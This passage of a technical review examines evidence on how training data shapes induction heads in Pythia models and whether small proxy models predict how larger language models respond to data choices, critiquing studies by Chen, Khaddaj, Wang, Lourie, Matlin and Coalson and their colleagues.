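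Here $L(z)$ is the loss on training sequence $z$, and $\hat H_{\theta_{\mathrm{sub}}}$ is the EK-FAC approximation to the Hessian for those weights alone. A positive score means that weighting $z$ slightly more in training would make the head better at induction.

For induction heads, the probe uses blocks of random tokens that repeat. At each position $t$, the researchers find the last earlier occurrence of the current token and take the token that followed it, $y_t$, as the correct continuation. The probe is

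$$f_{\mathrm{ind}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_t\left\langle r_t^{(m)},\,W_U[:,y_t^{(m)}]\right\rangle$$

where $M$ is the number of random sequences, $r_t$ is what the head adds to the residual stream at position $t$, and $W_U[:,y_t]$ is the unembedding vector of the correct token. The probe rises if the head adds more to the logits of the correct tokens.

The simpler probe, for previous-token heads, measures the average attention that the head gives to the preceding token in random text, so it depends only on the query and key weights. Since the attention pattern comes from the product of queries and keys, Chen and colleagues put both sets of weights into one block of the Hessian. For induction heads, they also computed separate scores for the value and output weights, then added these to the query-key score.

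Because the scores leave out the rest of the model, they measure a training sequence's direct effect on one head, which may be only part of its effect on induction. If a sequence helped only by improving the previous-token head that an induction head relies on, the scores would not count its contribution.

### Deleting and duplicating influential text

The researchers trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters from scratch, using the official settings and data order, and saved checkpoints much more often than in the public release. For each model, they chose one induction head and scored every training sequence from the period when the head formed. Each training step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens.

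| Model | Induction head | Training steps | Sequences scored | Duplicated | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | Layer 3, head 3 | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 (9.8%) | 100,000 (9.8%) |
| Pythia-31M | Layer 4, head 3 | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 (9.8%) | 120,000 (9.8%) |
| Pythia-70M | Layer 4, head 3 | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 (9.8%) | 100,000 (9.8%) |
| Pythia-160M | Layer 5, head 10 | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 (12.2%) | 80,000 (9.8%) |

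The researchers deleted a sequence by leaving it in place but blocking its gradient, so the model learned nothing from it and the order of the remaining data stayed the same. They duplicated the top sequences by inserting extra copies at a single point between steps 600 and 900, depending on the model. As controls, they deleted or inserted randomly chosen sequences. The paper says every intervention covered at most 10% of the samples, but the duplicated set for the 160M model was slightly larger.

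Deleting the top sequences weakened the induction head or delayed its formation at all four sizes, while deleting random ones made almost no difference. Duplicating the top sequences made the head form sooner than duplicating random ones did. The same was true of previous-token heads. For the previous-token head in the 160M model, the researchers deleted only 10,000 sequences, or 1.4% of those they had scored.

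The main measure in these experiments was the head's prefix-matching score, which measures only its attention. In the 14M model, the researchers also ablated the head and recorded how much the correct token's logit fell. The deletion, duplication and control runs ranked in the same order on both measures.

These experiments are much stronger evidence than a list of high-scoring texts because they test what happens when the data changes. However, duplicating the top sequences at first lowered the induction score in the 70M and 160M models. Chen and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that the head is forming faster, but the extra data they give in support shows a different effect, small fluctuations in the 14M model after the head has formed.

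### Repetitive text

The highest-scoring sequences in the 14M model contain a lot of repetition. One is an XML settings file that defines a series of colours, each with a long and nearly identical block of encoded text. Others include a PHP class, a question about topological spaces written in LaTeX, records from a database of Romanian university courses, and a page that just repeats "Aczg". A developer cleaning a training set would probably remove some of these sequences.

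Training on repetitive text favors attention heads that copy. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) describe repetition with two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the text. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. If 4 of 10 tokens are repeats and 2 of those 4 have the same continuation, the frequency is 0.4 and the reliability is 0.5. Both are high in a file of nearly identical XML blocks.

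Chen and colleagues built a control set that matched the top sequences on repeated pairs and triples of tokens, subject area and entropy (a measure of how varied the tokens are). Adding this set helped the head less than adding the top sequences. The scores must therefore also reflect some other property of the text, perhaps how far apart the repetitions are.

The same text also helps other induction heads. In the 14M model, the sequences that scored highest for one induction head overlapped heavily with those for the other two induction heads studied, and much less with those for three heads that do not perform induction. The researchers also scored the top 100,000 sequences for head 3 in layer 3 on every head in the model. Most heads that do not perform induction got scores about ten times lower than the induction heads. The method is therefore unlikely to be just picking out text that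 is hard to predict, because such text would affect heads of every kind.

### Half the influence without a few necessary examples

The top 10% of sequences accounted for up to 50% of the total positive influence on the induction head. Chen and colleagues conclude that a sparse subset of the data disproportionately drives the circuit's formation, but elsewhere in the paper they write that a sparse subset does not drive it. These statements are compatible only if the first is about how fast the head forms and the second about whether it forms at all.

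If the scores were pure noise, normally distributed around zero, the top 10% of the positive scores would still make up 26% of the positive total. The measured share is about twice that, so the concentration is probably real but less dramatic than "half of the influence" suggests. The top 10% is also a lot of text, amounting to 100,000 sequences, or about 205 million tokens, in the 14M model.

An influence score does not show what would happen if a sequence were missing and the model had to learn the same thing from other text. Suppose a head forms once the training data's total contribution to it reaches a threshold, and 10% of the sequences supply half of that contribution. Without them, the contribution per step halves and the head takes twice as long to form, but it still forms because every other sequence with some repetition also contributes.

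In most cases, models retrained with deleted data and models retrained with duplicated data ended up with similar induction scores, so the intervention mainly changed how soon the head formed. The head's score in the 14M model shot up between steps 1,200 and 2,000, but the top sequences were spread evenly through the period studied, so no unusual batch of text set off the jump.

In another test on the 14M model, the researchers replaced the high-influence sequences from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with ones from earlier or later in training. All the replacements worked better than random text, which suggests that one highly repetitive sequence can substitute for another.

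In the most striking experiment, the researchers blocked the gradients of a random 95% of the sequences, and the induction score still rose noticeably. The model still learned from about 51 sequences at each step, roughly five of which would have been in the top 10%. This is much like training with a smaller batch, and Pythia's optimiser, Adam, largely adjusts for the overall size of the gradients, so the model can keep learning at a reasonable speed. The remaining 5% contained the usual proportion of highly repetitive text, so the experiment shows that no particular sequences are necessary, but not that the head would form without such text.

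Deleting the top 10% of the ranking is a better test of whether the head needs repetitive text at all, but it leaves plenty of moderately repetitive text. In the 14M model, the deletions also began only at step 1,000, after about a million training sequences. Answering the question would require deleting a much larger share of the ranking, such as the top half, from the first step.

### One head and the whole mechanism

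In the 14M model, the interventions changed each head's induction score by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the 160M model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models have spare heads that can take over induction.

This makes the results for the 160M model harder to interpret. If deleting data weakens the chosen head but another head compensates, the model may lose much less of its ability to copy than the chosen head's score suggests. In apparent contrast, Tigges and colleagues found that circuits changed less over time in larger Pythia models. But they followed whole circuits through ordinary training in models of 70 million parameters and above, whereas Chen and colleagues compared individual heads after changing the data.

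Chen and colleagues' choice of head in the 160M model is questionable. Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in that model, though *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) and *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) both report that ablating one or two of its induction heads damages copying. Chen and colleagues studied head 10 in layer 5, which is not among the five strongest induction heads that *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) lists for the fully trained model. The list does include head 10 in layer 4, which Chen and colleagues used as their example of a previous-token head.

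Either the heads changed roles after the first 800 steps, or the retrained copy differs from the official model. In both cases, the data that forms a head early in training may not be the data that matters for the heads that do induction at the end of training.

Chen and colleagues also claim direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the first 50, and this advantage rose and fell with the induction score when they changed the training data. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because removing repetitive text could also harm other ways of using context. They concede they cannot rule out such confounders. Ablating the heads in the trained models would isolate their contribution better than changing the data.

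### Synthetic text based on the smallest model

If repetitive structure is what matters, artificial text with the same structure should also help. To test this, Chen and colleagues took the 2,000 sequences that most influenced the 14M model's induction head and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, describe their patterns as templates. This gave about 900 distinct patterns, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote a short program for each to generate new text of the same form. The researchers added this synthetic text to the training of all four models. For the 160M model, they also tried synthetic text based on its own most influential sequences.

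| Model trained | Model that supplied the patterns | Induction score without synthetic text | Score with synthetic text | Increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | Pythia-14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | 0.053 | 12.3% |
| Pythia-31M | Pythia-14M | 0.472 | 0.523 | 0.051 | 10.8% |
| Pythia-70M | Pythia-14M | 0.304 | 0.352 | 0.048 | 15.8% |
| Pythia-160M | Pythia-14M | 0.508 | 0.558 | 0.050 | 9.8% |
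| Pythia-160M | Pythia-160M | 0.508 | 0.521 | 0.013 | 2.6% |

Text based on the smallest model raised scores at every model size, by about 0.05 each time. The percentage increases differ mostly because the starting scores differ.

The researchers added different amounts of synthetic text to the models' training: 100,000 sequences for the 14M model, 20,000 each for the 31M and 70M models, and 10,000 for the 160M model. Each sequence may have had ten times as much effect on the 160M model as on the 14M model, or the benefit may level off after the first few thousand sequences.

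There is some evidence that the effect levels off as the amount of synthetic text grows. In a separate experiment on the 14M model, synthetic text worked better than the natural top sequences in amounts up to 50,000, but natural text worked better at 100,000. Chen and colleagues think the 900 patterns became too repetitive at that point. The 14M model had received an amount at which synthetic text had lost its advantage, while the other three had received amounts in the range where it worked best in the 14M model. Because the amounts differed in this way, similar increases cannot establish that the effect is equally strong at every model size.

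The table also compares each model only with a run that had no added text. It includes no run with other artificial repetitive text, such as random tokens repeated at intervals. Such text might have raised the scores just as much, in which case the influence scores would have contributed little to the result.

The strangest result is in the last row, where text based on the 14M model worked better in the 160M model than text based on the 160M model itself. Chen and colleagues see this as strong support for their view that the same patterns matter at every size, but it could just as well be evidence against it. If both models learned induction from the same patterns, the two kinds of synthetic text should have worked about equally well, yet one increase is nearly four times the other. The difference may come from DeepSeek-V3's templates, the choice of head or ordinary variation between training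 runs. Without repeated runs there is no way to tell, and variation that large would also cast doubt on the smaller differences in the table.

### The claim of scale invariance

Chen and colleagues conclude that the kind of data needed to speed up induction heads is "scale-invariant". Their four models cover an 11-fold range of total parameter counts, or a 70-fold range without the embeddings, which make up more than 90% of the 14M model. With 6 layers and a width of 128, that model has only about 1.2 million parameters outside its embeddings, compared with 85 million in the 160M model. The largest model is still tiny by current standards, and a trend that holds across this range could easily fail above it.

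The transfer experiment suggests that patterns found in a very small model can speed up the formation of induction heads in somewhat larger models from the same family. This is plausible for induction in particular, since previous-token heads formed after a similar amount of training in all the Pythia models that Trott tested. A behaviour that small models barely have would be a harder test of transfer.

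The study gives only examples for larger models. The researchers applied the method to OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and inspected the sequences that scored highest for the models' induction heads. These looked more abstract than the ones from Pythia-14M. They included texts in which a template repeats while some of the words change, such as an alphabetical list of words, a table of months and values, an episode list for a television series, and a list of search phrases with "hydroxide" misspelt in several ways.

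This resembles the shift from shared words to shared themes that Grosse and colleagues found, and if it is real, it is evidence against scale invariance. But OLMo and Pythia were trained on different text, so the lists could differ even if the two families' heads responded to the same things. A handful of examples is also too few to measure how abstract the repetition is. Chen and colleagues did not retrain either OLMo model, so nobody knows whether deleting these sequences would slow the development of their induction heads.

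A deletion experiment on a larger model would take less compute than the model's size suggests. Scoring the data took 11.6 GPU-hours for Pythia-14M, 47.3 for Pythia-160M and 384 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Retraining need only cover the early period in which the heads form. At the training speed that Biderman and colleagues reported for Pythia-12B, the first 1,000 steps would take about 500 GPU-hours. A deletion experiment with controls on a model of that size would therefore take a few times the roughly 800 GPU-hours that Chen and colleagues used for all their training and evaluation. Intermediate sizes would take less.

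### Two concentration figures that do not compare

The 50% figure from these small models is hard to compare with the one that Grosse and colleagues reported for their 22B model, because the two figures differ in model size and in nearly everything else.

| | Chen and colleagues | Grosse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Copying by one attention head | Log-probability of a whole completion |
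| Weights included | Those of the head | Those of the MLP blocks |
| State of the model | Early in training | Finished |
| Sequences scored | 0.8 to 1.2 million, 2,048 tokens each | Millions, 512 tokens each |
| Cut-off | Top 10% | Top 1% |
| Share of positive influence | Up to 50% | 12% to 52% |

The target alone could explain a large difference. Much ordinary text contains some repetition, so many sequences can help an induction head a little, while a completion about a rare subject may depend on much less of the data. Within the 22B model, the share held by the top 1% varied more than fourfold between queries. Sequence length also matters, because a sequence of 2,048 tokens often mixes useful and useless passages, which tends to even out the scores.

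Converting one cut-off to the other requires the full distribution. If the top 10% of sequences have 50% of the influence, the top 1% has at least 5%, the share it would have if all the sequences in the top 10% scored the same. The top 1% could have almost 50% if a few sequences score far higher than the rest. This range covers nearly all of the range measured in the 22B model, so the concentration of influence could rise, fall or stay the same as models get larger.

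The four Pythia models are a better basis for comparison because Chen and colleagues used the same method and the same kind of target for each. In all four, the scores followed a power law with an exponent close to 3. This suggests that influence is about equally concentrated in the highest-scoring sequences across models of 14 to 160 million parameters, at least for induction heads early in training.

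## Small models as stand-ins for larger ones in predicting the effect of data

Synthetic text based on Pythia-14M strengthened induction heads in models up to 11 times its size, but the most influential training sequences changed a great deal between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Whether the effects of data carry over from small models to large ones also matters when developers choose training data. Training a large model on every candidate dataset would cost too much, so they train a small one, called the proxy model, on each and assume that the large one, called the reference model, would respond in the same way.

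Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry tested this assumption in *Small-to-Large Generalization* by training small and larger language models on the same datasets and comparing the results.

### Ten training sets and six test sets

Six of the ten training sets came from single sources: a broad web collection, arXiv papers, books, Wikipedia, academic articles from Semantic Scholar, and Markdown files from a collection of code. Selection algorithms produced the other four, three with text that should help a model on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, and one with text that should hurt it.

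The smallest proxy had 40 million parameters, and the reference model had 760 million. Every model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so doubling the parameters also doubled the training text and quadrupled the compute. As a result, the models differed much more in compute than in size. A proxy with 57 million parameters used 175 times less compute than the reference model but was only 13 times smaller.

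For each test set, Khaddaj and colleagues plotted the 57M proxy's loss against the reference model's loss, with one point for each of the ten training sets. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that all the points lie on a straight line.

| Test set | What it contains | $R^2$, 57M proxy and reference |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Web pages | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the most sensible ending to a passage | 0.99 |
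| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a story passage | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 0.97 |
| The Pile | Mixed text from many sources | 0.89 |
| SQuAD | Questions about a given passage | 0.65 |

The 40M proxy, with 370 times less compute than the reference model, still tracked it closely on four of the test sets but much less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA. The 57M proxy had done very well on TriviaQA, so if these two results are typical, a fairly small reduction in size can make a reliable proxy unreliable on a task.

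The paper is inconsistent about how well the smallest proxy predicts the reference model's results. Its introduction says proxies with 370 times less compute are poor predictors in general, while an appendix calls their correlation with the reference model very strong. The appendix also says the main comparison used an 80M proxy with 85 times less compute, so the size of the model behind the table's values is slightly uncertain.

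A high $R^2$ is also easier to get when the training sets are very different. A model trained only on Markdown files will probably be bad at completing everyday stories whatever its size. A few extreme points like this can produce an $R^2$ near 1 even if the proxy misranks two similar web datasets, which is the kind of choice developers usually need to make.

The biggest limitation is that the "large" reference model has only 760 million parameters, slightly fewer than the smallest model that Grosse and colleagues studied. The experiment is good evidence that models of about 57 million parameters can stand in for one of 760 million on most of these tests, but it provides no direct evidence about models with tens of billions of parameters.

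### Ranking datasets by guessing

On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, some proxies did no better than random guessing, but their losses still correlated strongly with the reference model's. This is possible because accuracy depends only on which answer the model rates highest, while loss depends on how much probability it gives the right answer.

Suppose a proxy trained on code gives the right ending to a story a probability of 2% and a wrong ending 5%. Trained on web pages, it gives the right ending 4% and the wrong one 6%. It picks the wrong ending both times, so its accuracy is unchanged, but its loss on the right ending falls from 3.9 to 3.2. Over a whole test with four options per question, the results might look like this invented example:

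| Training set | Proxy loss | Proxy accuracy | Reference loss | Reference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4.4 | 25% | 3.0 | 45% |
| Books | 4.6 | 25% | 3.2 | 38% |
| Code | 5.2 | 25% | 3.8 | 29% |

The proxy's accuracy is no help in choosing a dataset, but its loss ranks all three correctly.

A small proxy model can be useful in data research even if it does a task poorly, as long as its loss responds to the data in the same way as the reference model's. Poor performance is a bigger obstacle in circuit research. Lieberum and colleagues could not look for a small version of Chinchilla's multiple-choice circuit because the smaller Chinchilla models could not do the task.

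However, the correlation is between two losses, and a lower loss does not guarantee better answers. Training on more fluent text could make all four endings more probable, which would lower the loss on the correct ending without making the model better at picking it.

### Average loss and individual questions

A change in training data can have the same effect on two models' average loss even if its effect on every test question differs between them. In a hypothetical test with two questions, switching the training set from code to books lowers the proxy's loss by 0.4 on the first question and doesn't change it on the second. The same switch lowers the reference model's loss by 0.4, but only on the second question. The average falls by 0.2 in both models, so they seem to respond identically.

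Khaddaj and colleagues checked for this by calculating $R^2$ separately for each question. In the examples they show, one from each of three tests, $R^2$ was 0.97 for HellaSwag, 0.91 for LAMBADA and 0.65 for SQuAD. The 57M proxy tracked the reference model closely on the great majority of HellaSwag questions, but agreement was weaker across the SQuAD questions. The HellaSwag average therefore reflects agreement on individual questions, but the proxy is not a reliable guide to a particular SQuAD question.

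These results cover individual test questions but don't show which individual training examples matter, because each comparison replaced the whole training set. If training on Wikipedia helps both models with a trivia question, the small one might have learned from articles that repeat the same names, and the larger one from articles that explain the relevant fact. Their losses could rise and fall together on every question even though removing a given article would affect only one of them.

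### Datamodels and the linear datamodeling score

A datamodel addresses the question about training examples. It is a simple function that predicts a model's loss on one test example $z$ from the list of training examples used. The usual version gives every training example $i$ a fixed weight $\tau(z)_i$ and adds up the weights of those in the training subset $D$:

$$\hat f_z(D)=\sum_{i\in D}\tau(z)_i$$

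The direct way to find the weights is to train many models on random subsets, record each one's loss on $z$, and fit the weights by regression. This takes far too much compute for a language model, so Khaddaj and colleagues used TRAK, an approximation based on influence functions. TRAK treats a trained model as if its output were linear in its parameters, and uses a random projection to shrink each example's gradient to a few thousand numbers.

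The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well the weights predict the results of real training. Researchers train models on $m$ random subsets $D_1,\dots,D_m$, then compute the rank correlation between the actual losses and the predicted ones:

$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho_{\text{rank}}\Big(\big\{f(z;\theta(D_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \big\{\hat f_z(D_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

Here $f(z;\theta(D_j))$ is the loss on $z$ of a model trained on $D_j$. Suppose training examples A, B and C have weights of −0.3, −0.1 and +0.2. The predictions are −0.4 for a model trained on A and B, −0.1 for A and C, and +0.1 for B and C. The LDS depends only on the order of the predictions, so it doesn't matter that real losses are never negative. If the actual losses are 2.0, 2.4 and 2.3, the datamodel ranks the best subset correctly but reverses the other two, and the LDS is 0.5.

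To test a proxy, the researchers took the weights from a small model and the actual losses from the largest one. They tested only image classifiers, all of them versions of ResNet-18 with different widths. On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled photos, the LDS was 0.21 when the weights came from the largest model itself and at least 0.19 when they came from smaller proxies. They describe the smallest proxy as 1,000 times smaller than the largest model, but the parameter counts they list, about 242,000 and 181 million, differ by a factor of about 750. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the score dropped sharply only for proxies more than 1,000 times smaller than the largest model.

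Losing only a tenth of the score over such a range is impressive, but the score was low to begin with. Two sets of weights that each have a correlation of about 0.2 with the truth could have almost nothing in common. The similar scores therefore show that small and large classifiers were about equally useful for predicting the largest one, but their weights for individual images could still have been very different. Some examples do suggest that the weights were similar. For a photo of a great white shark, many of the same images ranked as most helpful (other great whites) and most harmful (tiger sharks) for classifiers of three widths.

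Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low scores to the limits of current estimation methods and to randomness in training. They acknowledge that better methods might show a different relationship with size. The result may also not carry over from image classifiers, which assign one label from a fixed list, to language models, which learn many skills from the same text. A larger language model learns some skills that a small one lacks.

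### Choosing training data with a smaller proxy

For language models, the closest test of agreement on individual examples uses datamodel weights to select training data. Khaddaj and colleagues computed these weights for 80 million passages, using models with 125, 350 and 760 million parameters. For each of two target tests, SQuAD and LAMBADA, they averaged a passage's weights over many test questions and kept the passages with the lowest predicted loss. They then trained 760M models on the selected passages, which made up about 9% of the pool.

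Text selected with any of the proxies gave much better results than random text. The benefit began to shrink only when the proxy's training compute was about a quarter of the reference model's, which is roughly the gap between the 350M and 760M models.

This is useful evidence that a proxy can find good training text for a larger model, but weaker evidence that the two models agree. With about 7 million passages to choose, two models could select quite different ones and still both favour, say, text in a question-and-answer format. The weights are averages over a whole test, so the experiment cannot show whether the models agree about which passages matter for a single answer. The largest difference in size was also only sixfold.

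Using the smaller model also saves less compute than the difference in training compute suggests. Training the 125M model took 34 times less compute than training the 760M model, but scoring all 80 million passages took far more compute than training either model. The researchers estimate that the whole procedure needed about six times less compute with the smaller model.

### Rankings that change with the learning rate

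The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can reverse a small proxy model's ranking of datasets. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a web dataset called DCLM with a version that had more of its repetitive text removed. GPT-2 small did better with the original at one common learning rate and better with the version with less repetition at a slightly higher one.

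They explain this with an approximation for a single training step. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\nabla\ell$ the gradient on the training data and $\nabla\ell_{\mathrm{val}}$ the gradient on held-out text, the held-out loss changes by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\mathrm{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell^\top H\,\nabla\ell$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the held-out loss. The first term measures how well the training data points the model towards the held-out text. The second measures the harm from overshooting, and it grows with the square of the learning rate. Suppose $\nabla\ell_{\mathrm{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell$ is 1 for dataset A and 0.8 for dataset B, while $\nabla\ell^\top H\,\nabla\ell$ is 10 for A and 2 for B. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0079, so A looks better. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.07, so B looks better.

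Developers normally adjust the learning rate to suit the dataset before training a large model, so a fair test should compare a small proxy model's ranking of datasets with that of larger models tuned separately for each dataset. Wang and colleagues made this comparison with 23 datasets, proxies of 70 to 125 million parameters, and target models of up to 1 billion. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the proxies and GPT-2 Large was below 0.75. Choosing a dataset from the top of a proxy's ranking could raise the larger model's loss by more than 0.25 compared with the best choice.

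Much lower learning rates, around 0.00001 to 0.000001, raised the correlation above 0.92 for all three proxy designs. A model trained this way learns very little, so its loss mostly reflects how closely the training data resembles the held-out text. The researchers prove that the ranking is reliable for a simplified kind of network that is wide enough, but the evidence for real language models is experimental.

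The correlation below 0.75 seems to conflict with the $R^2$ values near 1 in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. Tuning and the choice of datasets are likely reasons for the difference. Many of the 23 datasets were variations on one source, such as the Pile with one kind of text removed or DCLM with stricter or looser filtering, which made them harder to rank than Wikipedia and Markdown files. A proxy trained in the standard way seems to work well for identifying a very unsuitable dataset but much less well for choosing between two good ones.

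### Experiments on models of 4 to 268 million parameters

Tuning also determines whether very small models show any regular trend with size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them on models of 67 to 134 million, and tested them on a model of 268 million. A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters $p$ and training tokens $d$:

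$$\mathcal L(p,d)=\epsilon+\frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}}+\frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, and $\zeta$, $\eta$, $\iota$ and $\kappa$ are constants to fit. The researchers saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size. They saw a clear one with 64 combinations, but it became accurate only with 256. Small models need a longer search because fewer settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

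Searching this widely is practical with small models. If training text grows in proportion to model size, 1,024 runs of a 34M model take about as much compute as one run of a 1B model.

Even a well-fitted law was reliable only near the sizes used to fit it. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on separate samples of runs, the laws gave similar predictions for small models but very different ones for much larger models, because the estimates of $\epsilon$ varied. This uncertainty changed which of two transformer designs was predicted to do better at larger sizes. The design that did better at the tested sizes was predicted to stay ahead if both had the same $\epsilon$, but to eventually fall behind if each had its own.

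They recommend small-scale experiments for comparing model designs, but not yet for comparing datasets. Models trained on the same data tend to have similar abilities if they have the same loss on that data, so a researcher can judge a new design by its loss alone. This doesn't work when the data changes, because two models with the same loss may be good at different things. Khaddaj and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring loss on each test, but a proxy's loss on general web text would be a poor guide to which dataset produces better answers.

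The tuning results are also a reason for caution in interpretability, because researchers usually study public models trained with one set of settings at each size. If the smallest models are the hardest to tune, some of the differences between Pythia-14M and Pythia-160M could come from settings that suited one better than the other.

### Past influence and future usefulness

A training example that influenced one model is not necessarily a good one to give the next model. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a position paper that reviews other people's experiments and reports no new ones. They point out that text that helped a model acquire a skill may be redundant once it has the skill, while other text becomes useful only after the model has learned something else. A small proxy model could therefore undervalue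 advanced material because it never learned the basics that make the material useful.

The length of training can also change which dataset is best. Matlin and colleagues cite experiments on models of up to 7 to 9 billion parameters in which carefully filtered text lost its advantage over unfiltered text once the models were trained on it repeatedly. A small proxy needs fewer tokens, so it might finish training before the filtered text runs out, which would make that text look like the better choice for a larger model.

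They want researchers to use attribution to find general properties of useful text, then test those properties on new data against methods that need less compute, such as quality classifiers, giving both approaches the same total compute. They say their position fails if attribution does not perform better.

The main example in a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a small language model can identify individual pieces of text that matter to a larger one. They used EK-FAC to find the training text that made Pythia-160M produce toxic language. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Scoring single tokens worked much better. When the researchers penalised the model for learning roughly 2% of the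 tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. Tokens chosen with the 160M model also worked for models of up to 1 billion parameters.

This result is encouraging because the proxy's choices of individual tokens were useful for a model about six times larger. But the larger models might have scored different tokens highest, and toxic language may be an easy case because it often depends on a few recognisable words. The larger models also trained on the same text that the proxy had scored. As Matlin and colleagues note, the study does not show whether the approach would work on new text, or whether a simple classifier could find the toxic tokens with less compute.
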